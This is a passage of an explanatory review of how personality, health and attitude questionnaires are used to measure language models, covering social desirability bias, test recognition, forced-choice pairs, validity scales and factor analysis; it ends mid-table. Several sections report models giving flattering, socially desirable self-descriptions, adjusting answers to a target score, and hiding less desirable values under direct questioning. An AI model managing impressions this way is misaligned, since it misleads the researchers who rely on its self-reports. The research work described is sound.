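All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) tested four somewhat later ones in April 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. The models answered four health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", with the items sent either in separate calls or all together. The table gives the range of average scores across the four models. Higher scores mean worse health or heavier drinking, except on the lifestyle questionnaire, where they mean healthier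 habits.

| Questionnaire | Items separate | Items together | Published human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 13.0 to 15.8 | 7.6 to 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 13.5 to 17.5 | 5.6 to 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT) | 2.5 to 13.1 | 2.7 to 10.3 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (FANTASTIC) | 59.6 to 64.4 | 70.8 to 75.2 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the scores moved significantly towards better health when the items appeared together. Both exceptions concerned alcohol, where GPT-4o's scores hardly changed and GPT-4o mini's indicated more drinking.

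O'Malley interprets the shift as probable social desirability bias, but the human averages suggest that more desirable answers aren't always less accurate. On anxiety, depression and lifestyle, every model's answers were closer to the human average when it was given the whole questionnaire. An isolated question about feeling hopeless may imply that the respondent is a patient, whereas healthy people also fill in full screening forms. O'Malley warns that the human samples don't match the vague persona in the prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

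*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) reports average Big Five Inventory scores for GPT-5, a more recent model. The model scored 4.69 for both openness and conscientiousness, 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, all more desirable than the human averages. But its extraversion score was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. The study didn't vary how many items the model saw, so it can't show whether the effect of batch size persists.

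### Do models recognise the test?

Salecha's co-author Johannes Eichstaedt said in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the models "catch on" that they are taking a personality test. Two results support this. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time when shown five random items. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to single items shifted about as much as they did when it answered items in batches of five.

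The second result is stronger evidence, because a model can identify a test when asked without the test's identity affecting its answers. Claude 3 passed the identification test as easily as GPT-4, but the answers of its two versions shifted much less.

Newer models know enough about popular questionnaires to choose answers that produce a particular score. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four of these questionnaires. When asked which trait or value an item measured, the models scored 0.94 on average, where 1 is perfect. When asked to choose the answer that would produce a given score, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, compared with about 1.7 points for random choice on a five-point scale.

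Much of this doesn't require remembering the questionnaire, since anyone who knows what extraversion is can tell that "is talkative" measures it. When the models were asked to reproduce an item from its number, their attempts were no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait was. Han and colleagues also told the models which score to aim for, so their results show that a model can adjust its answers to a target, but not that it does so without being told.

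*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) provides evidence that recognisable content matters. When the researchers reduced the cues to the trait in BFI items, the trait explained 24% of the variation in answers, down from 49%, and the share fell in all eight models. Obvious items therefore produce more orderly profiles. But items with weaker cues may also be poorer measures of the trait, so the decline doesn't prove impression management.

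#### Copying, training and accurate self-description

A model could also copy the first few answers in a batch if they are flattering. Copying can't explain the shift that Salecha and colleagues found with a single labelled item, where there was nothing to copy, but it could enlarge the shift in a batch.

Training may also lead to socially desirable answers, since a model taught to be warm, careful and calm might describe itself that way whether or not it recognises a test. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 open-weight models before and after instruction training, asking every item in a fresh context. Agreement with items about warmth, meaning and positive feelings rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

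Agreement with items about distress, flaws and lust for power changed by only 0.04 on average, but it rose sharply in some developers' models and fell sharply in others'. Training therefore added flattering claims much more consistently than it removed unflattering ones. Earlier in the work, the quarter of models that reported such states least averaged 0.19 on distress items when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical human. Plisiecki and colleagues call this socially desirable responding "by proxy", because the developer manages the impression through the training data. However, a model's denial that it is overwhelmed by its emotions may also be accurate.

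In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) used a survey method that partly hides its purpose. Respondents judge short descriptions of people whose nationality, religion, job and other characteristics vary together. This makes it less obvious that the survey is about prejudice, which reduces social desirability bias in human respondents. Instruction-tuned models still tended to judge marginalised groups more favourably, and some rated Syrians as more welcome than Poles, the reverse of the human pattern. The descriptions named each group openly, so the names alone may have been enough to trigger the trained response.

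Finally, the desirable answers may be accurate. GPT-5's profile fits this explanation fairly well. An assistant that is careful, kind and calm but doesn't go to parties would score high on conscientiousness and agreeableness, low on neuroticism and near the middle on extraversion. A general tendency to give desirable answers should have raised extraversion too, as it did for GPT-4. However, Ye and colleagues describe research in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them in response to indirect prompts.

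#### Telling the explanations apart

Three of these explanations make different predictions about the same item:

| Condition | Model recognises the test | Model copies earlier answers | Training produced a desirable self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, no label | weak effect | weak effect | already desirable |
| One item, labelled as a personality test | more desirable | no change | no change |
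| Many items, with undesirable earlier answers inserted | stays desirable | becomes undesirable | stays desirable |

More than one process may affect the scores, so a researcher should compare the sizes of the effects. GPT-4's agreeableness score was already 3.64 with isolated items and rose to 4.41 in batches of 20. Training could account for the first score, and recognition of the test for part of the rise.

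Longer prompts might also change the answers for reasons unrelated to recognition. O'Malley suggests keeping prompt length constant, either by placing the items among neutral filler or by stating the purpose in one version and concealing it in the other. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct test of impression management. The model rates statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" after reading either that its answers are confidential or that they will be public and traceable to it. If the expected audience affects the answers, the two sets should differ.

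None of these tests shows whether a desirable self-description is true. That requires evidence of what the model does outside the questionnaire.

### Pairs of equally desirable statements

Pairing equally flattering statements prevents a respondent from choosing the more flattering one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji built a Big Five questionnaire from such pairs. They started with 98 items from the International Personality Item Pool and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rate every item 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 9, for how desirable it would be in an adult. To check the method, the researchers had the same models rate 100 adjectives, and the results correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

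An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs. The statements in each pair had to measure different traits, with each trait appearing 12 times and each combination of traits three times. The program first minimised the largest difference in desirability within any pair, then the overall mismatch. The largest difference was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. One pair was "Am the life of the party" (6.47) and "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45).

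The format is a graded forced choice. The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement fits better and by how much, with 4 meaning "about the same".

#### From comparisons to trait scores

Simply counting preferences would have the drawback of ordinary rankings, where a higher score on one trait forces a lower score on another. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that infers the traits behind the comparisons. Each statement $j$ has a utility for respondent $i$, meaning how well it fits:

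$$\mu_{ij} = a_j\,\theta_{i,t(j)}$$

Here $\theta_{i,t(j)}$ is the respondent's level of the trait that statement $j$ measures. The number $a_j$ is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed statements. For a pair $p$ with left statement $L$ and right statement $R$, the answer depends on the difference:

$$\eta_{ip} = \frac{\mu_{iR} - \mu_{iL}}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad P(Y_{ip} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta_{ip} - \kappa_{p,k-1})}}$$

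The thresholds $\kappa$ mark how large the difference must be for an answer of at least $k$. For ordinary ratings, the researchers used the same kind of model but replaced the difference with a single statement.

#### Honest and fake-good answers

Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families responded to 60 statements as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. The models rated the statements separately and also compared them in pairs.

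Okada and colleagues measured faking as the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. With ratings, all nine models showed large shifts in the desirable direction on all five traits. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, although some models still shifted noticeably.

However, the pairs recovered the intended profiles less accurately than the ratings did. Under honest instructions, the correlation between a persona's intended and estimated traits was often lower for pairs than for ratings, though it stayed above 0.50 for most models. The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because they provided 60 answers and the pairs provided only 30.

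The matching has a more basic drawback. Desirability usually follows the keying of a trait's items, so equally desirable statements tend to point in the same direction. If neuroticism is reversed and scored as calmness, all 30 pairs contain either two statements that express good traits or two that express a lack of them. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both had a desirability of 9.00. If the two statements reflect their traits equally strongly, the difference in utility between them stays the same for someone who becomes one unit kinder and one unit calmer, so that person should give the same answer as before.

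The test therefore barely detects a change that improves all the traits together, whether the change is real or faked. The instruction to make a good impression produces such a change, so part of the reduction in faking results from the format itself.

The recovery correlations don't rule this problem out. With neuroticism reverse-scored, the trait correlations that the researchers used to generate the personas average 0.31, so the mean of a persona's five traits accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.31)/5 = 45% of the variance. A test that measured everything except this mean without error would still capture the other 55%, and would correlate with the intended traits at about √0.55 = 0.74. It would be better to check whether the pairs recover each persona's mean across the five traits.

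Matched pairs are thus useful for testing whether a model is more conscientious than open, but much less useful for testing whether it is as good on every trait as its ratings suggest. The experiment also used personas that were explicitly told to fake their answers, so it doesn't show how much a model's default character exaggerates without such instructions.

### Validity scales from clinical testing

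Clinical psychologists check whether someone answered a test sensibly before they interpret the scores. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire used in diagnosis, has validity scales for this purpose. Some detect inconsistent answers or a habit of giving the same answer whatever the question, and others detect when people exaggerate their problems or claim to be implausibly virtuous.

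Scales that detect fixed answers transfer easily from people to models. *MindShift* (2025), which gave the MMPI to language models, excluded the small Falcon-7B Instruct model because it answered "yes" to 96% of the items, a pattern that would be just as uninformative from a person. But a model that consistently describes itself as kind and calm would pass this check.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapted the clinical approach to models' confidence in their own answers. Twenty models answered 524 questions, then decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The share of wrong answers a model kept was the counterpart of the scale for implausible virtue. One Qwen reasoning model kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, so its decision to keep an answer gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right.

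Cacioli classified four of the 20 models as invalid. In the other 16, decisions to keep an answer correlated weakly with its correctness (0.18 on average), though the correlation was significant in most of them. None of the four invalid models had a significant positive correlation. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent validity results when they had to decide how to approach a question before answering it, so a model that passes in one format needs testing again in another.

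This method works because the questions have correct answers. Personality items don't, so clinical scales for implausible virtue ask about virtues that hardly anyone has. A person who claims never to lose their temper, for example, is probably exaggerating. The assumption that these virtues are rare fails for language models, because a chatbot that makes the same claim may be accurate.

Such a scale may also fail to measure anything separate from the rest of the profile. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time. Scores derived from the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a standard measure of this bias in people, had a correlation of 0.91 in absolute value with the main dimension on which the models differed. Removing all variation related to those scores would therefore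 remove most of that dimension, including any real differences between the models.

A validity scale for language models would need flattering claims that researchers can check, such as "I never state something false with confidence". They could compare the model's answer with its record on factual questions, much as Cacioli compared confidence with correctness. A model that agreed with the statement despite making many confident errors would be giving a socially desirable answer that its record shows to be false.

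## Fitting and testing a factor structure

Agreeing too readily and giving flattering answers both create correlations between items that measure different traits. The two habits affect different pairs of items, so factor analysis can often separate them. It can also test whether the five personality factors found in people describe a language model's answers.

The analyst normally explores the loadings first, then tests the structure that theory predicts, adds a factor for response habits if the fit is poor, and compares groups last. The order matters because comparing two groups' loadings makes little sense if the structure fits neither group.

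### What the loadings look like

In an exploratory analysis, the analyst chooses the number of factors and lets every item load on all of them. Many sets of factors fit the data equally well, so the software then rotates the solution to find one in which most loadings are either large or close to zero.

The table gives invented loadings for four BFI items, calculated from the answers before recoding.

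| Item | Trait-driven, factor 1 | Trait-driven, factor 2 | Keying-driven, factor 1 | Keying-driven, factor 2 | One factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is talkative" (extraversion, forward) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "tends to be quiet" (extraversion, reverse) | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| "worries a lot" (neuroticism, forward) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| "is relaxed, handles stress well" (neuroticism, reverse) | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

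In the trait-driven solution, the two extraversion items load on one factor with opposite signs. In the keying-driven solution, "is talkative" loads on the same factor as "worries a lot" because both are forward-keyed, although they measure different traits. The single factor in the last column reflects desirability, because its loadings are positive for the items that make a respondent look good. Respondents who differed only in how readily they agree would also produce a single factor, but all four of its loadings would be positive.

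These patterns can be told apart only if the questionnaire has both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, with flattering and unflattering ones of each. If all the items were forward-keyed and flattering, agreement and desirability would produce the same loadings. The software returns as many factors as the analyst requests, so getting five is not evidence of a five-factor structure, and the analyst has to check which items load together.

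### Fit indices, method factors and invariance

A confirmatory factor analysis tests a structure the analyst specified in advance. For example, extraversion items may be allowed to load only on extraversion, with their loadings on the other factors fixed at zero. The software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data and measures the remaining mismatch with a chi-square statistic, $\chi^2$. A correct model should have a $\chi^2$ close to its degrees of freedom, $df$, which is the number of variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities the software estimated.

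Three indices put this mismatch on a more convenient scale. With $N$ respondents, and with the subscript 0 for a baseline model in which no items correlate, they are

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}} \qquad \text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi_0^2 - df_0} \qquad \text{TLI} = \frac{\chi_0^2/df_0 - \chi^2/df}{\chi_0^2/df_0 - 1}$$

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the mismatch per degree of freedom, so lower is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of the baseline model's mismatch that the model removes, and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is similar but penalises models with more free parameters. By the usual convention, fit is acceptable if the CFI and TLI are at least 0.95 and the RMSEA is at most 0.06.

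Suppose 100 respondents answer a 12-item extraversion scale. The data contain 78 variances and covariances, and a one-factor model estimates 12 loadings and 12 error variances, which leaves 54 degrees of freedom. If $\chi^2$ is 145 for this model and 480 for the baseline, which has 66 degrees of freedom, then the RMSEA is 0.13, the CFI is 1 − 91/414 = 0.78, and the TLI is 0.73. This model fits badly even though it explains most of the correlations.

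When the fit is poor, the analyst can add a method factor, such as one for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content. If the fit improves and the trait loadings stay large, the answers reflect both the trait and acquiescence. If the trait loadings shrink towards zero, acquiescence was producing most of the correlations between items.

Testing invariance between two groups, such as people and simulated people, is worthwhile only after that. Each item's loading $\lambda_i$ and intercept $\alpha_i$ may differ between the groups.

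Configural invariance requires the same items to load on the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings $\lambda_i$, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts $\alpha_i$. Researchers need scalar invariance to compare average scores, because unequal intercepts can make two equally extraverted groups score differently. Analysts add these restrictions one at a time and often reject a restriction that lowers the CFI by more than 0.01.

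### The BFI-2 in three models

Sühr and colleagues applied this procedure to BFI-2 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each model answered as 100 fictional people, in fresh contexts and again in shared ones.

They first extracted five components with the same rotation that Soto and John used for human data. None of the models reproduced the five clear blocks of loadings found in people. GPT-4 came closest, with a few recognisable blocks and some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, while GPT-3.5 showed none of them. When they dropped the personas and varied only the first answer, Llama 2's items fell into two components.

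The confirmatory results are in the table. All columns except the last two are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, shared context | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2, fresh contexts | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
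| GPT-3.5, shared context | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, fresh contexts | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4, shared context | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, fresh contexts | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

The alphas would be acceptable in most studies, but every model's fit falls far short of the cut-offs. The fit indices depend on the pattern of the correlations between items, which alpha does not measure. GPT-4's alpha of 0.92 implies an average correlation of 0.49 among the 12 items of a scale, but a single trait doesn't explain why some of those correlations are much higher than others.

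People's answers don't reach the cut-offs either. With one factor per trait, the structure fits GPT-4's answers in a shared context almost exactly as well as it fits people's. The human figures for all five traits together come from a different questionnaire, the 50-item IPIP, so that comparison is less direct.

People and GPT-4 differ most clearly in the table when the factor model splits each trait into its three facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. Human fit improves from 0.79 to 0.90, while GPT-4's falls to 0.55. But the code that Sühr and colleagues published doesn't allow the facets of a trait to correlate. Each facet has four items, so only the 18 of 66 item pairs that share a facet can correlate. Even if all 18 correlations were perfect, the average across all pairs would be 0.27 and alpha could not exceed 0.82. Alpha is higher than that for both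 people and GPT-4, so this model should fit neither well. The human value comes from Soto and John's analysis, which almost certainly allowed the facets to correlate. GPT-4's drop is therefore weak evidence that its answers lack facets.

Soto and John's model fit the human data acceptably or nearly so once they added an acquiescence factor. When Sühr and colleagues added one to their model, the software could not find a solution for any of the language models. The same study found a strong tendency to agree in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so this failure doesn't mean that acquiescence was absent. The study's published code gives each item its own loading on the extra factor, while Soto and John kept those loadings equal. The software therefore had to estimate two loadings per item from only 100 questionnaires. A version with equal loadings would be easier to fit and closer to what acquiescence means.

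The sample is also small for the five-trait model, which has 130 parameters to estimate (60 loadings, 60 error variances and 10 correlations between factors) from 100 respondents. Fit indices tend to look too poor when a sample is this small relative to the number of items. Fitting the same models to 100 randomly chosen human questionnaires would show how much of the misfit comes from sample size.

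Sühr and colleagues did not run a formal invariance test, because no structure fitted the language models well enough. They concluded that the BFI-2 is not invariant from the different loadings and the poor fit. This evidence is strong for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it shows that the five traits overlap more than they do in people, but not how much worse the structure fits than it would in a human sample of the same size.

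### The case for valid scores

Serapio-García and colleagues made the strongest case that personality questionnaires can give meaningful scores for language models. They created 1,250 simulated respondents by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as one of a person who likes to remodel homes, with five introductory phrases and five lists of answer options. Each of 18 models answered 419 items in the role of every respondent. The items came from the IPIP-NEO-300, the BFI and 11 tests of related characteristics, including aggression, creativity and values.

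A model's scores counted as valid only if they met every criterion. The items of each scale had to be consistent with one another. The two questionnaires had to agree on each trait, and this agreement had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The scores also had to relate to the 11 other tests as people's scores do.

| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Margin over different traits | Average correlation between different traits |
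|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The last column is the first number minus the second, ignoring the sign of the correlations. Five models reached the 0.40 margin and had at least adequate results on the other tests: GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and three instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more. Llama 2 Chat 70B missed the margin by 0.01, and all six base models failed clearly.

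Flan-PaLM 62B had average reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s. The model saw each item in a fresh context, so it could not copy its earlier answers. The IPIP-NEO-300 has nearly equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered alpha. The model's answers must therefore have followed the content of the items.

Scores also correlated sensibly with other tests. In Flan-PaLM 540B, more conscientious simulated respondents placed more value on achievement (a correlation of 0.74) and conformity (0.73), as conscientious people do. More recent models are similarly consistent. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 on the BFI when 11 models answered as personas. These are close to the human values, although the BFI is less balanced and so more open to acquiescence.

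By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the correlation of 0.90 between the two questionnaires is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two methods were nearly the same. Each simulated respondent was given the same self-description and the same list of options for both. The 1,250 respondents also came from only 50 descriptions, each in 25 formats, so the sample contains only 50 different characters.

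The correlations between different traits are also high. They averaged 0.56 in GPT-3.5, so a description that led to a high score on one trait tended to shift the others too. Serapio-García and colleagues explored the factor structure but did not make it a condition for passing. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Sühr and colleagues, since a model can give consistent scores on each trait even if the traits overlap too much to form five distinct factors.

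### Model, personas or item meaning?

When a model answers a questionnaire as many different personas, the structure in its answers could come from the model, the mix of personas, or the meaning of the items. Studies that change only one of these can help separate their effects.

In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the base models received the same descriptions and items as the instruction-tuned models, but their scores on the two questionnaires were unrelated. Personas and item wording are therefore not enough to produce related scores, and the model must also be able to work out how a described person would answer. The researchers suggest that this draws on the same abilities as following instructions and understanding language. If so, the structure would be a sign of the model's competence rather than of a personality of its own.

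The factor structure also depends on the personas. Someone's hobbies and diet are weak evidence of how much they worry, so a persona built from such details leaves that trait largely unspecified. If a description suggests a generally pleasant and successful person, the model's answers may raise the scores on every desirable trait at once. Richer descriptions supply more of the structure. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as those people. The correlations between questionnaires closely resembled the human ones, but the prompts already contained the human pattern of Big Five scores.

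Item meaning is the hardest source to rule out. "Is talkative" and "is outgoing, sociable" mean nearly the same thing, so a model that applies one to a character will usually apply the other. People do this too, but it becomes a problem when a model links items that sound related and are unrelated in people. Memory of the questionnaire could strengthen such links. Lin lists exposure to the items during training as a threat to validity, and Han and colleagues found that models can usually identify which trait a BFI item measures. Newly written items would remove the effect of memory, but a model could still link them by meaning.

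To tell whether a model's answers reflect a trait or only the meaning of the items, a researcher needs cases where human data differ from what the wording suggests. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested seven indirect effects (where one score might influence a second through a third) that were absent from its human data. The combined answers of 37 models showed four of them, apparently because the models filled in plausible connections.

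### Simulated samples of real people

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees and had it complete the whole questionnaire in one reply. The profiles included facts such as age, education and role, but not the employees' answers. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

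To compare factors, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. For the loadings $x_i$ of a model's factor and $y_i$ of the matching human one, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

A $\varphi$ of 1 means that the loadings are proportional, and researchers often treat 0.85 as fair similarity. But $\varphi$ can also be high when the loadings follow different patterns. If four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in human data and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model's data, $\varphi$ is 0.94 even though the order is reversed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels 500 times and checked whether the real $\varphi$ was higher than the values obtained with shuffled labels.

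| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest congruence, but the evidence is much better for work performance. The chance value for engagement is high, perhaps because all its items have similar positive loadings, so shuffling them changes little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead attribute it to the questionnaire's 17 items and three factors, but that seems less likely and can't be the whole reason, because the performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors and a chance value of only 0.37. Seven models had no usable factor solution for work performance. Two had none for each of the questionnaires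 about change, where the table counts them as failures.

Related scales were also less distinct in the models' answers than in people's. One check divides the average correlation between items from different subscales by the average correlation between items from the same subscale, and a ratio above 0.85 suggests that the subscales are not distinct. On average, 67% of subscale pairs exceeded this threshold in the models' answers, compared with 33% in people's. On all four questionnaires, a general factor explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the shared variance in the models' answers than in people's.

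Acquiescence was a small part of this. On average, the models agreed more than people did by 0.24 human standard deviations. In all 31 models checked, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that models turn a profile into one overall impression, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every scale. They also suggest that models reuse a number chosen early in the reply. They could not test this second explanation by separating the items, because they analysed the factors only for replies that contained the whole questionnaire.

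They also link the models' high alphas to their narrow use of the scale. But a narrow range doesn't raise correlations by itself, because halving every answer's distance from the midpoint leaves all the correlations unchanged. The answers must also vary less in ways specific to single items, as we would expect if every answer follows from the same short profile.

#### A baseline without a language model

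Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the models with a Gaussian copula, which generates artificial answers with the same distributions and correlations as a set of real ones. They fitted it to the answers of the 163 employees whose profiles the models had not seen. On an overall measure of similarity to the human data, which did not include factor structure, the copula scored 0.82 and the best language model 0.81. The real answers of the 100 employees whom the models simulated scored 0.89.

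They conclude that a language model adds little to what the human correlations already provide, which is right for a researcher who has such data. But the copula had learned from 163 completed questionnaires and the model from none, so the best models' ability to match it shows that they can predict fairly well which answers go together. More importantly, the copula reproduced human reliabilities and correlations without any understanding of work or attitudes, so these statistics can't show that a respondent has the trait.

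#### Richer profiles and stronger loadings

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) varied how much information a model received about the person it simulated, from none to a full set of survey answers. They gave Big Five questionnaires to four recent models and compared networks of correlated items in the simulated and human data.

Gemma-4-31B's answers formed the expected five groups of items with every type of prompt, including one with no information about the person, so personas can't explain the structure. If that prompt was the same for every simulated respondent, the correlations must have come from early answers that varied at random and later answers that the model kept consistent with them in the same context. The other models' answers followed the expected grouping less regularly. Qwen 3.5 Plus fully matched the human grouping with only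 one type of prompt, and without personal information its agreeableness items did not form a usable group.

No model achieved metric invariance with people, regardless of how much information it had about them. More than half the items had significantly different loadings, and many of these were stronger in the simulated data. In a second dataset, the items in the human data did not form five clean groups either, because agreeableness, openness and neuroticism were partly mixed. Simulated data can therefore depart from the textbook structure and still match human data, so researchers need human data from the same questionnaire as a reference.

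The result also varies with the questionnaire. Münker, in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, compared six models with people on a questionnaire about styles of humour. The models' factor correlations had little in common with the human ones, whereas those from different subsamples of people closely matched each other.

### Structure across 244 models

Persona studies show how a model represents different people. To study differences between models, Zierahn and colleagues first assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning how well the items suit and cover what they are meant to measure. The original items, written for people, did not meet their standard, but items adapted for language models could. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models.

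The five-factor structure still did not appear. Four of the five traits merged, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. A correlation of 0.92 means that two traits share 85% of their variance, so a model's score on one of the four would nearly determine its scores on the other three. Zierahn and colleagues had adapted the items, so the merging can't simply be attributed to statements about parties or other experiences that a model doesn't have.

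The broad factor may come partly from mixing base and instruction-tuned models. In comparisons of the two versions, tuning moved scores in the socially desirable direction, so traits would correlate across a sample containing both kinds of model even if they were unrelated within each kind. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because if half the models were base models, the two groups would have to differ by nearly seven within-group standard deviations on every trait to produce a correlation of 0.92.

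In a smaller study with similar results, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom and colleagues (2024) compared the latent structure of people's and language models' answers to personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not measure the same constructs in both, and that the human constructs may not exist in language models. Factor analysis cannot establish the second conclusion, because a trait could exist without appearing in answers to these items.

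### Which method factor do models show?

Human Big Five ratings contain two well-known biases, acquiescence and a bias towards desirable answers known as "halo". Replication Index, a blog on psychological measurement, describes a 2009 model by Anusic and colleagues that separates the two.

This mixture is different in language models. When different models answer as themselves, a lean towards one end of the scale matters much more than it does in people, as Meyer and colleagues found in 56 models. When recent models answer as personas, acquiescence is small and the main distortion is a general factor that resembles an exaggerated halo effect. A single model with one prompt and fresh contexts produces no real correlations between items, so its answers have no structure of any kind.

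The merged traits in the 244 models also look like a halo effect, but the correlations alone don't prove it. A tendency to choose high numbers would merge the traits in the same way if most of the items were flattering and forward-keyed. Separate loadings for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would show which explanation is correct.

Low variance makes all these results less certain. Suppose that, on each of two items, 98 of 100 simulated respondents answer 4 and two answer 5. The correlation between the items is 1 if the same two respondents answer 5 on both, 0.49 if only one respondent does, and −0.02 if none does. A single answer can decide whether the items appear to share a factor. Sühr and colleagues had to drop a few items that had no variance. For the 244 models, differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores, so a small bias shared by several traits could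 dominate the correlations between those traits.

Adding rows to the data helps only if they come from new respondents. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found five factors that replicated almost perfectly, with a congruence of at least 0.957 between two halves of the data, but the CFI of the confirmatory model was only 0.53. These results are compatible because high congruence shows that the two halves produce similar loadings, while a low CFI shows that those loadings leave many correlations unexplained. However, the data contain only 25 different respondents, because the rows are repeated runs of 25 models. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test of whether the factors replicate. Most items stayed on their factors in that test, but one factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

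## Applying the checks to political, moral and value scales

Questionnaires about politics, morals and values mostly ask about the world rather than the respondent, so fewer of their items are meaningless for a language model. A model can answer whether the rich pay too much tax, while a question about going to parties doesn't apply to it. However, many models stay neutral on political and moral questions or refuse to answer, and many attitude tests have few reverse-keyed items. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, has none.

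Without reverse-keyed items, a tendency to agree can look like a political position. Suppose a test includes the two invented statements below, the first left-wing and the second right-wing.

| Respondent | "The state should run the railways" | "Private companies should run the railways" | Score from first only | Score from second only | Score from both |
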